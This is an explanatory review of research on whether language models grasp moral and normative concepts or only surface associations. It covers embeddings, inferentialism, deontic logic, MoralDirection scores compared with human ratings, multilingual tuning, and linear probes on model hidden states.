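# Empirical evidence on how language models represent moral and normative concepts

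## What it would take for a language model to have a normative concept

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. They will give a moral verdict on almost anything a user describes, and for several years researchers have tried to find out what produces those verdicts. The models may use "wrong" roughly as a competent speaker does, or they may have learned only which words tend to appear near "wrong" in writing, which would often lead to the same answers. The same question arises for non-moral uses of words such as "ought", "permissible", "rude" and "unwise". Philosophers call all words that evaluate or direct, including "wrong", normative.

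Suppose someone tells a model that Maya read her flatmate's diary while the flatmate was at work, and the model answers that this was wrong. That answer alone is weak evidence that the model has the concept of wrongness. A speaker who has the concept would also accept that Maya ought not to have done it, that an unlocked door did not make it all right, and that the flatmate has grounds for complaint. The speaker would drop the verdict on learning that the flatmate had asked Maya to read the diary. The speaker would not conclude that Maya broke the law, or that keeping a diary is wrong, and would make all the same judgments if "diary" were changed to "private journal".

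Inferential competence here means that wider skill of drawing the inferences a word licenses and rejecting those it does not, across rewordings and new cases. The alternative is surface relatedness, a sensitivity to which words occur in similar contexts, regardless of what inferences they license. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a model stores words.

### From text to vectors

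A model computes with numbers, so every word in its vocabulary has a list of them, a vector, which researchers call the word's embedding. Nobody writes these lists by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain how training produces them, using word2vec, an algorithm from 2013. Word2vec starts with random vectors and works through a large body of text. When it reaches "tablespoon of apricot jam", it treats "jam" as a true neighbour of "apricot" and draws some random words, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix", as false ones. It then estimates the probability that a word with vector c is a neighbour of a word with vector w:

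P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

Here c·w is the dot product, the sum you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A larger dot product gives a probability closer to 1. After each estimate, the algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the dot product for "apricot" and "jam" and lower it for "apricot" and "Tolstoy".

Over a whole corpus, this gives words that appear in similar contexts vectors that point in similar directions, even if the words never share a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. A reader who finds it described as sautéed with garlic or served over rice can guess that it is a leafy green like spinach. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Even raw counts of how often a word appears near "pie",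 "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia give "information" and "digital" a cosine of 0.996, compared with 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. Current language models, as Arai and Tsugawa (2024) describe in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) over enormous amounts of text, and their vectors for a word vary with its context. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it using the tokens that came before. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses h_ℓ(w, c) for the hidden state of word w in text c after layer ℓ. "Wrong" starts with the same vector in "she caught the wrong train" and in "what she did was wrong", but its hidden states soon differ.

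Training a language model to predict the next word does not settle how it learns to do so. For example, a model could correctly predict "stay" after "She was free to leave, so nobody could say that she had to" by relying on familiar phrases or by keeping track of what being free to leave rules out.

### Why closeness does not separate "good" from "bad"

Opposites are the classic difficulty for the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Good" and "bad" can both describe ideas or reasons, and "right" and "wrong" overlap in much the same way. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) gives a typical result from GloVe, another model with one fixed vector per word. GloVe's nearest words to "small" include "tiny" and "little", but also "large" and "big". This hardly matters for finding documents on a topic, but it matters a great deal for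 moral verdicts, because a system that judged meaning by closeness alone would treat "that was right" and "that was wrong" as near-paraphrases.

Cosine similarity is also nearly useless for telling word relations apart in some models that take context into account. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tested three open-weight models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, including synonyms and antonyms, from WordNet, a database of English word relations, along with 1,000 unrelated pairs. Past the first layers, cosine similarities were almost identical whatever the relation, with only a slight difference returning at Llama's last layer. Diera and Scherp also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off hidden states. At its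 best layer, the Llama probe identified antonym pairs with an accuracy of 0.98 and synonym pairs with 0.74, compared with 0.68 and 0.49 for Pythia-70M. So the larger model's hidden states do contain the information that two words are opposites, even though cosine similarity doesn't show it.

According to *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020), a small sample of labelled pairs is enough to train a map that partly separates antonyms from synonyms, even in the older word2vec, GloVe and FastText vectors.

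The 0.98 result does not prove, though, that Llama relies on more than co-occurrence. Antonyms appear in the same contexts, and they also appear together unusually often. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) measured this in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Its score for how far a pair's co-occurrence exceeds chance averaged 2,309 for antonymous adjectives and 120 for synonymous ones. The antonyms also appeared closer together and tended to come in a preferred order. Cao and colleagues warn that models may use these regularities as a shortcut in sentence-completion tests instead of relying on knowledge of antonymy. The same worry applies to probes. Diera and Scherp kept the probe's training words out of its test set, but this does not control for word pairings in the model's own training text.

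*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) adds to the doubt. A baseline that ignores context beat three language models on antonymy, perhaps because antonymy depends partly on which words are usually paired. Cao and colleagues note that "hot" goes with "cold" but not with "chill". A model could learn many such pairs without understanding what follows from calling an act wrong.

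Sorting good things from bad would not be enough for a model to have the concept of wrongness either, because something can have bad valence without being wrong. Valence is how good or bad something sounds, or how good or bad people consider it, by any standard. An earthquake has very bad valence, but nobody did wrong. Someone who calls the earthquake wrong misuses the word, even if they are right that earthquakes are bad.

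### Meaning as a role in inference

Inferentialism, the view in philosophy of language that a word's meaning consists in its role in inference, gives a fairly precise account of what is missing. Brown (2025), in *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology*, describes two sides of this role, the conditions that entitle a speaker to make a claim and the further claims it commits them to. Robert Brandom, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, holds that grasping a concept is "mastering its inferential use", by which he means the practical skill of telling what follows from a claim and what does not. For example, someone who says that Leo is a lion is committed to Leo being a mammal, even if they have never thought about it.

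Some of the moves that matter connect language with the world. Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom draws on, included moves from perception into language (seeing a red post-box and calling it red) and moves from language into action (saying "I shall kick the ball" and kicking it). Normative words bear mostly on the second kind. A person may reason from "repeating the gossip would gratuitously harm someone" straight to "I shall not repeat it". Inferentialists hold that "it is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm" puts that practical reasoning into words, so that others can challenge it or rely on it.

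Chrisman, in *Inferentialism as an Alternative to Expressivism*, applies this to "ought" with the example of a chess teacher who tells a novice that they ought to open some lines if the opponent is behind in development. The teacher thereby commits to there being facts that support the move. The teacher also licenses the novice to make it when those facts hold, and so cannot fairly criticise the novice for doing so. If the novice asks for an explanation, the teacher must give one. In Warren's 2015 formulation, quoted by Brown, the moral "ought" licenses approval of people who do the act and guilt for failing to do it, whatever the person's own goals. The duty to keep a promise therefore applies even to somebody who does not care about promises, while the chess advice applies only to somebody who cares about winning.

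"Ought" also has to keep its meaning inside larger sentences. "If James ought to pay, then he will pay" does not assert that James ought to pay. "Either Alex is there or Sarah ought to go" and "Alex is not there" together imply that Sarah ought to go. It is easy to test a language model on inferences like these, and they distinguish a word's role in reasoning from its associations fairly well.

Inferentialism is contested as a theory of meaning. Expressivists explain moral words through the attitudes they express, and Brown suspects that inferentialists will need something close to expressivism once they turn from moral talk to moral thought. Arai and Tsugawa propose inferentialism as the best general theory of meaning for language models, but grant that the proposal needs more empirical support. Inference can serve as a test whichever theory of meaning is right, because a speaker who accepts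 "you must leave" and denies "you may leave" has not mastered "must".

### The square of "must" and "may"

Logicians have worked out exactly which inferences hold between the most basic normative words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which defines the other words in terms of "obligatory". An act is permissible if not doing it is not obligatory, and impermissible if not doing it is obligatory. It is omissible if doing it is not obligatory, and optional if neither doing it nor not doing it is obligatory. Every act is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible, and knowing which one determines whether each of the other words applies to it.

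| The act is | You must do it | You may do it | You must not do it | You need not do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obligatory | true | true | false | false |
| optional | false | true | false | true |
| forbidden | false | false | true | true |

"You may" and "you must not" have opposite truth values in every row of the table. They are contradictories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines as propositions that cannot both be true and cannot both be false. "You must" and "you must not" are only contraries, because they cannot both be true but are both false in the middle row. "Must" also implies "may", but not the reverse. If returning a borrowed car is obligatory, then not returning it is not obligatory, so returning it is permissible by definition.

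"Should" is weaker than "must", since it usually expresses a recommendation rather than a requirement, but "you should" and "you should not" are contraries in the same way. If there is no reason for or against wearing the blue shirt, "you should wear the blue shirt" and "you should not wear the blue shirt" are both false. This is easy to miss in English because "should not" looks like the plain denial of "should", but it advises against the action. The plain denial is "it is not the case that you should", which recommends nothing. So a model that rejects both sentences about the shirt has made no logical error, and a test that scores it as inconsistent is faulty.

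Accepting both that an act is required and that it is forbidden looks like an error, but the whole deontic square of opposition rests on the principle that obligations never conflict, which philosophers dispute. Someone who promised one friend to come to a party and another to stay away might sincerely say that they must go and must not go. A fair test of consistency has to avoid such dilemmas.

### What each hypothesis predicts

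Diera and Scherp state the contrast for pairs of words. If a model encodes only co-occurrence, a word should lie as close to its antonym as to its synonym, but if it encodes the relations themselves, the two distances should differ. The same reasoning applies to whole moral judgments, where the two hypotheses predict different results when an experimenter edits the text.

One kind of edit changes the wording of a case but keeps its meaning. For example, "Maya read her flatmate's diary without asking" can become "Maya went through the private journal of the woman she lives with, who had not agreed to it". A competent speaker gives both the same verdict. If surface relatedness drives a model's answer, its verdict should shift with the vocabulary, especially when the edit adds a cue word, such as "morally", that may trigger a response whatever the case described. Asking whether it is "morally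 acceptable" to put milk in tea does not make this a moral problem, but a model that responds to the cue may start to treat it as one.

The other kind keeps nearly all the words and changes the meaning. "Maya read the diary with her flatmate's permission" and "Maya read the diary without her flatmate's permission" differ by one preposition. Researchers use the term "minimal pair" for two texts like these, which differ in a few words but require different judgments. A model that relies on surface relatedness should give almost the same verdict for both, while a model with inferential competence should reverse its verdict.

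A model could easily pass any one of these tests without having the concept. A program that called everything wrong would give the same answer however a case was reworded, and one that only reacted to the word "without" would get the diary pair right. Passing all the tests without the concept is much harder, especially on new cases, where a model cannot rely on similar examples in its training text.

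Actual models may well land somewhere between the two hypotheses. Direction is a good example, because inference has one and cosine similarity does not. Every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, while the cosine of the two words is the same in either order. Diera and Scherp reversed the order of their general-and-specific pairs to test whether Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states encoded the direction of the relation. Probe accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 on one relation but from 0.89 to 0.65 on its converse, and stayed at 0.91 on unrelated pairs. So the model represents direction to some extent, but unevenly. The counterpart for normative words would be a model that reliably infers "may" from "must" but too often also infers "must" from "may".

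Competence of this sort comes in degrees. People learning a second language often master some of its words for obligation long before others. Similarly, a model might use "wrong" correctly in everyday stories but not inside a conditional, or handle "must not" but fail on "need not". Philosophers disagree about whether even flawless use would amount to grasping a concept, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) finds no unambiguous outside criterion for telling real understanding from a good simulation. Experiments can still show how far a model's competent use extends and where it breaks down.

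## Moral directions in sentence embeddings

The earliest attempts to find moral judgment inside language models used sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. These attempts grew out of research on prejudice, since a model that learns a society's prejudices from text might also learn its norms. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that word vectors trained on ordinary text reproduce human stereotypes, such as those about which professions suit women. Their Word Embedding Association Test takes a word's average cosine similarity with a set of pleasant words and subtracts its average cosine similarity with a set of unpleasant ones.

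### Asking an encoder yes-or-no questions

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, turned moral judgment into a comparison of distances. To score the act of murdering people, they took the question "Should I murder people?" and the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model from 2018, converted each of these into a vector, and they computed

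score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

A positive score means the question lies closer to "yes". The final score is the average across ten forms of question, including "Is it okay to…?", "May I…?", "Is it polite to…?" and "Is it exemplary to…?". Taking a second biscuit may be okay without being exemplary, so the average measures something like general approval and cannot separate what a person may do from what they should do.

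To choose verbs to test, the team ranked about 20,000 verbs from a word2vec model by their association with pleasant and unpleasant words and kept the 50 at each end. The "Dos" include "cherish", "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee", and the "Don'ts" include "murder", "torture", "miscount" and "suppurate". The question-and-answer scores separated the two lists well, averaging −0.007 for the Dos and −0.369 for the Don'ts. These scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the original association scores, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none.

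That correlation compares two embedding models with each other, not with human ratings. It is still of some interest because the models learned from different text by different methods. But the verbs were not chosen for their moral content, and the individual scores reflect this. "Rot" scored −0.551, slightly lower than "murder" at −0.515, and the lowest score, −0.763, went to "negative", which does not name an act.

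It is hard to judge whether an act is wrong from the verb alone, so Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) next added context. Their longer article, also called *The Moral Choice Machine*, found that "kill time" scored above zero and "kill people" below it. Between them, from highest to lowest, were "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos" and plain "kill". Other results were much less sensible. "Torture prisoners" was among the Dos, and eating animal products scored worse than killing people.

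They also found that the system was easy to fool by adding pleasant adjectives. "Harm people" scored −0.058, one of the worst results they recorded. Harming "good people" scored −0.035, and harming "good, nice and friendly people" scored −0.021. With seven pleasant adjectives before "people", the score rose to +0.019, though a competent speaker would not excuse the harm because the victims are nice.

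The same article retrained the encoder on different texts, including news from three periods between 1987 and 2009, books going back to 1510, and a mixture of religious books and national constitutions. The scores changed depending on the text. Marrying and becoming a good parent ranked near the top after training on the 1987 news. After training on the 2008–09 news, they ranked lower, while going to work and to school ranked higher. But scores also changed for actions that the retraining text never mentioned, so a change in score does not necessarily reflect what the text endorsed.

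### MoralDirection

In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with Sentence-BERT, a version of Google's BERT with extra training that makes whole-sentence vectors comparable. The correlation with the word-association scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88, though the comparison again included no human ratings. They also tried a method that did not use the answers, in which they looked for a possible direction for right and wrong in the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) had earlier looked for a "gender direction" in word vectors by taking the differences between paired words for men and women and finding the line along which those differences mostly lay.

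Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, developed this into a method called MoralDirection, which works in four steps:

1. Choose a set of good, bad and neutral verbs. The supplement lists 64, from "smile", "cuddle" and "volunteer" to "slander", "pollute" and "murder", with "eat", "travel" and "talk" in between. (The paper's methods section gives the number as 54.)
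2. Put each verb into the ten question templates, such as "Should I lie?", encode the questions with Sentence-BERT, and average the ten vectors. This leaves one vector per verb.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the verb vectors are most spread out, then the line at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The unit vector along the first line is the moral direction, m.
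4. Encode any new phrase as a vector u and compute score = u · m, the dot product. Dividing by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", puts the results between −1 and 1.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors differ most, without using labels for which verbs are good. Because the templates are the same for every verb, these differences come from the verbs, so the moral content comes from the choice of verbs.

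For Sentence-BERT, the first principal component explained 25.64% of the variance among the verb vectors. The paper calls this the majority, but it is only about a quarter. The first component does stand out from the rest, and the next two had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.03 and −0.01). For the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first two components explained 12.11% and 7.86% of the variance, so no single direction was dominant.

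The human ratings came from two studies using the same 117 questions. Of these, 23 used a verb alone ("Should I kill?"), 82 added a context ("Should I kill time?"), and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", which mean little without context. In the first study, 29 volunteers in Darmstadt answered yes or no to each question, and adding context changed their answers significantly. The second study recruited 282 paid online participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 234 from ten countries after removing people who failed control questions or gave nearly the same answer throughout. MoralDirection's scores correlated with the share of "yes" answers at 0.78 in the first study and 0.79 in the second.

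Some of the individual scores, with human answers rescaled so that 1 means everybody said yes and −1 that everybody said no:

| Phrase | MoralDirection | Darmstadt volunteers | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
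| eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The order is roughly right at the extremes. The method handles "killing time" impressively, since the phrase shares its verb with the worst item on the list. But it gives helping old people a barely positive score, well below the 0.5 for "helping" on its own, and it gives eating meat a strongly negative score, although most online participants accepted it.

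The results depend heavily on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues repeated the analysis with three random sets of 64 common verbs, and the resulting directions correlated with human ratings at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A new set of verbs from the original Dos and Don'ts gave a direction that agreed with the first one at 0.92. The encoder therefore contains a fairly stable contrast between the two lists, but a researcher who hasn't already sorted the verbs may miss it.

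They also tested MoralDirection on 966 pairs of short statements from Commonsense Morality, a dataset in which a small edit makes an acceptable act unacceptable. In one pair, the narrator shoots at a paper target in the first statement and at a person in the second. MoralDirection preferred the acceptable statement 84.16% of the time without training on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence than the correlations because the statements in each pair share most of their words. But MoralDirection could still be reacting to the few words that differ. In another pair, the narrator hides during a game of hide and seek in one statement and from a partner who is angry that "I had cheated on her" in the other, and the word "cheated" alone could be enough to identify the unacceptable one.

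### Five languages and a second round of training

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) showed in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* how much MoralDirection depends on the encoder. They translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and one single-language model for each language. At first they made each sentence vector by averaging the model's vectors for the sentence's tokens. They then repeated the test after giving the models further training, described below. The table gives the correlation with the online participants' ratings in each case.

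| Encoder | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, plain average | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, plain average | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| single-language models, plain average | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, after tuning | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| single-language models, after tuning | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

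Plain averages mostly showed no correlation, with a few exceptions, while tuning produced a strong correlation in every language. These results are weak evidence about Czech, Arab or Chinese morality because none of the online participants came from countries where Czech, Arabic or Chinese is the main language.

The tuning used MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs labelled according to whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The shop was shut all day" contradicts "She bought bread there at noon". The labels have nothing to do with right and wrong. Training moves a sentence's vector towards the vectors of sentences it entails and away from those of sentences it contradicts. Training each single-language model took about 36 minutes.

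One explanation of the improvement is that the models had already learned which acts people condemn, but other differences between sentences obscured this in a plain average of token vectors. Half an hour of tuning on pairs like the one about the shop is unlikely to have taught a model that torture is bad. The few successes before tuning, such as 0.70 for the Chinese model, also fit this explanation.

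The contradiction labels may also have helped separate good acts from bad ones. Training on context alone tends to leave opposites close together, as GloVe does with "small" and "large", while training on contradictions pushes them apart. Training on inference may therefore be what arranges good and bad acts along a visible axis. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with an encoder tuned to the same extent on sentence pairs that share a topic but have no labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. Under either explanation, the "moral direction" attributed to BERT belongs to a retrained BERT. Plain averages from an ordinary English BERT correlated with people's answers at −0.13.

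An encoder trained on inference may not be good at it. To test the scores on ordinary language, Hämmerl and colleagues ran the tuned models on film and television subtitles in English, German and Czech. A sentence and its translation should get similar scores, so the team read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps for each combination of models. These worst cases are informative, but they don't give an overall error rate.

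Many of the errors came from single words. "Traitors like you!" scored +0.19 with the English model and −0.56 in German, probably because the English model treated "like you" as something nice. XLM-R gave "They're dying to meet you" a score of −0.31. It gave "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", +0.65, presumably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. It also gave the German for "I'll strangle you!" +0.90, which nobody could explain. The Czech for "You're a murderer!" scored +0.38, perhaps because the Czech word for "murderer" resembles a Russian word for "doctor".

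### Why "not" gets lost

Hämmerl and colleagues also tested the models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They expected negation to cause problems, so they removed "not" or "never" from two statements and reversed the sign of the scores to compensate. For example, "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "It can be right to kill a human being". They then found that the models also gave bad scores to statements that merely condemned something bad. Most people would accept that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do, so that statement should score well. The team changed "worst" to "best" and reversed the sign of that score too.

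Even after these repairs, none of the models matched the pattern of human answers from any country in the comparison. The questionnaire includes an attention check, "It is better to do good than to do bad." The models' scores for it ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive.

Reversing the sign is itself a questionable repair. One statement was that people should not do disgusting things, and its replacement was that they should. As with the blue shirt, "should" and "should not" are contraries, so a person can reject both. A single score from bad to good cannot show this.

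An invented example shows how averaging can lose a negation. Suppose that every word has a fixed score on the moral axis, with "kill" at −0.9, "not" at −0.1, and "should" and "I" at 0. If a sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then its score is the average of their scores:

"should I kill": (0 + 0 − 0.9) / 3 = −0.30

"should I not kill": (0 + 0 − 0.1 − 0.9) / 4 = −0.25

A competent speaker answers no to the first question and yes to the second, but the averages are almost the same. Giving "not" a higher score doesn't fix this. To raise the second question to +0.30, "not" would need a score of +2.1, and if "help" scores +0.9, "should I not help" then gets (2.1 + 0.9) / 4 = +0.75, a clearly positive score for not helping. Negation has to reverse whatever it applies to, but in an average "not" adds the same amount to the sum whatever the other words are.

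Real encoders do more than average word vectors, though some do only slightly more. For its basic tests, the 2020 article used a version of the Universal Sentence Encoder called a Deep Averaging Network, which averages the vectors of words and word pairs and passes the result through a small neural network. The word pairs and the network let it treat "not" specially to some extent. Still, its rating of a harm as acceptable once the victims had enough pleasant adjectives is what averaging would produce. Sentence-BERT differs more from the toy example because its layers let "not" alter the hidden state of "kill" before averaging. Yet Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that it too sometimes mishandled negation. Current chat models do not compress a question into one averaged vector before they answer, so how they handle negation needs separate tests.

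### Fairness and the other foundations

Later researchers tested whether embeddings capture finer moral distinctions than a single direction from bad to good. In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) examined 1,536-dimensional sentence embeddings based on GPT-3.5. Half of the test sentences described acts that people judged fair, and half described acts they judged unfair. Fitz built a fairness axis by adding the vectors of phrases such as "it was beneficial" and "it was joyous" and subtracting those of phrases such as "it was harmful" and "it was sad".

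Fitz then mapped the embeddings using a method from topology, the mathematics of shape. The method divides the axis into overlapping intervals, groups the sentences in each interval by their full vectors, and draws a line between any two groups that share a sentence. On the resulting map, fair and unfair sentences fell into two separate regions, which Fitz describes in one place as linked by a single cluster of ambiguous sentences and in another as unconnected. The axis therefore sorts these sentences much as people do. But this is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the model understood fairness, because the method arranges the map along an axis that Fitz built to include joy and sadness.

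Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, looked for the moral foundations themselves, counting virtues and vices as ten separate elements: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. They compared three versions of the sentence encoder SimCSE. The first was the standard version, which its developers had already trained on entailment and contradiction pairs. The second had further training on about 31,600 unlabelled tweets, and the third was trained on the same tweets with human labels for the ten elements. The labelled training pulled together tweets with the same moral label and pushed apart tweets with different ones.

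Park and colleagues then used an algorithm to cluster the words in an independent moral dictionary. The best number of clusters was two for the standard encoder, which they connect with MoralDirection's split between dos and don'ts, and nine for the encoder trained on human labels, close to the ten elements of the theory. With the number of clusters fixed at ten, they measured purity, the share of words in a cluster dominated by their own element. Purity was 0.56 for the standard encoder, 0.45 after unlabelled training and 0.71 after labelled training. The standard encoder therefore captured some of the finer distinctions, but they became clear only after training on human labels.

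The labels also introduced some unintended associations. In the labelled encoder, tweets about care ended up fairly close to tweets about purity. Both groups contained the word "god", particularly in tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Tweets about betrayal and subversion were also close, and shared the words "Obama" and "protest". Some apparent relations between moral concepts therefore reflect the topics people were tweeting about in those years.

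### Whether the axis is moral

MoralDirection's axis may track valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a verb is) without tracking wrongness in particular. The way its verbs were chosen makes this likely. Many came from lists by Jentzsch and colleagues, who selected verbs by their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words and confirmed the choice with AFINN, a dictionary that rates words for positive or negative feeling. An analysis that looks for the largest difference between verbs such as "cuddle" and "brutalise" can easily find pleasantness instead of wrongness.

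The human ratings do not show whether the axis tracks morality or general approval, because participants answered "Should I…?" questions rather than judging whether anything was wrong. Nearly all of them said yes to having savings and having fun, which are prudent or pleasant but not morally required. The correlation of 0.78 with such answers is what an axis of general approval would produce. Hämmerl and colleagues made a similar point about "They're dying to meet you", which the English model scored at +0.73. They thought this score reflected positive feeling more than moral concern.

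Schramowski and colleagues also used their moral direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by blocking any next word that took the sentence's score below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, the chance of at least one toxic text in several unprompted attempts fell from 0.43 to 0.07. Under a stricter threshold, the model continued the prompt "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with "angel" or "honest person". These continuations are pleasant but no more moral than the "employee or contractor" that the looser threshold allowed.

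Some evidence supports reading the axis as moral. "Killing time" scores well despite its verb, and the low score for eating meat is hard to attribute to unpleasant words, though it may reflect writing about the ethics of meat. These cases are far from settling the question. Settling it would require items on which the two readings disagree, such as a toothache, which is bad but not wrong, and charming a lonely neighbour out of their savings, which is wrong but described in mostly friendly words. An axis on which a toothache scored as badly as a theft could still have produced most of the results above. Experiments that alter a model's hidden states can compare moral evaluation with other kinds of evaluation more directly, since they show which kinds a change affects.

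## Reading moral distinctions from the hidden states of language models

A language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, which gives researchers much more to examine than one vector per sentence. Their main tool is the linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Diera and Scherp used to identify antonyms.

### How a probe works and what can fool it

To build a moral probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, say a thousand short stories that people have sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. The researcher runs each story through the language model and saves one hidden state h from one layer, often the state at the last token. The language model itself does not change. The probe consists of a list of weights w, as long as the hidden state, and one further number b. It estimates

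P(unacceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

This is word2vec's formula for neighbours, plus a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels. The researcher tests the probe on stories left out of training, and usually repeats this at every layer. Because w has as many entries as a hidden state, it is also a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between two probes' weights therefore measures how similar their directions are.

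Testing on unseen stories is essential because hidden states have many entries and moral datasets are often small. If each hidden state has 2,048 entries and there are 64 examples, some probe can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task, which trains a probe to predict arbitrary labels from the same hidden states. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

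A control task does not show whether a probe relies on wording that correlates with the labels. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) paired everyday scenarios from public moral datasets with two templated questions each. One template began "Given the social rule that" and named a norm, while the other asked about the outcomes for the people involved. A probe at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly on held-out items. Shi then wrote 32 new items in fresh wording and compared the probe with programs that used only the words of the text.

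| Classifier | Held-out items from the same templates | 32 newly worded items |
|---|---|---|
| probe on hidden states | 100% | 59% |
| statistics of single words | 100% | 50% |
| statistics of word pairs | 100% | 44% |
| hand-made list of keywords | 88% | 75% |

The probe got 19 of the 32 new items right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. Without the new items, the probe would have looked perfect. Shi also tested the probe on each of the four sources after training it on the other three. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% on three sources but 52% on the fourth, where both versions of the question opened with nearly the same words.

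### Six moral foundations

Pairing moral sentences with neutral ones is one defence against misleading wording. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used 240 such pairs, whose sentences had similar length, grammar and topic. An invented example is "He left the injured dog by the road" and "He left the broken bicycle by the road". Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate sentences from hand-written examples, and automatic filters removed poor ones. Each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) had 40 pairs, 32 for training and 8 for testing.

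Reblitz-Richardson mainly used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and no chat training. He averaged its hidden states over each sentence and trained one probe per foundation at each layer. For every foundation, at least one layer's probe reached 100% accuracy. But with only 16 test sentences per foundation, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. All six first-layer probes scored at least 94%, and the model has done little to combine words by that layer, so vocabulary may be enough for this task. The probes also only had to separate moral content from neutral content, which does not require telling right from wrong.

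The angles between the six probe directions are more informative than the probes' accuracies. Their cosines would be near 1 if the model had a single direction for "this is about morality", and near 0 if it represented the foundations with nothing in common. At layer 7 the cosines averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority (angles of roughly 79 to 71 degrees). The directions are therefore mostly distinct but share a component.

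To test whether the shared component was moral, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way on sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.013. Training them with one common pool of neutral sentences instead of matched ones raised the average to 0.53, higher than for the moral probes. The choice of neutral sentences can therefore create a shared component, and the matched pairs seem to have removed most of that effect.

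Even so, the comparison set is not ideal, because tense and topic have no obvious reason to share a direction, whereas all six foundations concern how people should treat one another. Six related non-moral subjects, such as kinds of illness, might also share a component. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotive. Much the same doubt applies to MoralDirection.

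Some further checks support the idea that the model learned these distinctions:

- Before any training, probes on the same network scored 51%, which is chance. They reached 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000. The probes alone therefore cannot account for the accuracy.
- The larger OLMo-2 7B and a model with a different internal design, OLMoE, gave similar angles.
- On longer stories about moral dilemmas, the directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner more than 90% of the time. But the cut-off between "moral" and "neutral" moved, and the probes used as classifiers fell to 61% in the 1B model and 54% in the 7B model.

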